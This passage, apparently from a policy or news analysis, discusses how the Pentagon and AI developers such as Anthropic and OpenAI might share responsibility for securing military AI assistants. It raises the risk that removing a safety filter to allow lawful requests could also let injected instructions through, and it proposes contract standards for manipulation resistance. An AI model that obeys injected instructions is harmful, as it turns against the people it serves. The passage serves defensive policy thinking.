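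The Pentagon also wants companies to place few limits on its own use of their models, which caused its dispute with Anthropic. OpenAI builds safeguards into the military version of ChatGPT but makes it available for "all lawful uses", according to TechRadar. The Pentagon could remove limits on what the military may ask a model to do and still require the model to resist instructions injected by others. But the same filter may enforce those limits and block injections, so removing it to permit a lawful request could also let an injection through.

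Developers have good reason to say they cannot guarantee safety alone. Anthropic acknowledges that its automatic checks do not eliminate risk, and advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems. A developer usually cannot see the classified documents an assistant reads, and the military chooses which files and tools to connect to it. But only the developer can retrain a closed model, and it knows far more than the military does about how the model behaves under attack.

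A workable division of responsibility would make the developer and the military each accountable for what they control. The developer would report how its model performs against adaptive attacks and give notice before changing it. The military would limit the assistant's permissions and test the complete system on its own network. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want purchasing standards that require resistance to manipulation, and the Pentagon could use Section 1513 to put such requirements into contracts. Without them, an officer could approve a tool because the developer had tested the model, while the developer assumed that the military would test the rest of the system.
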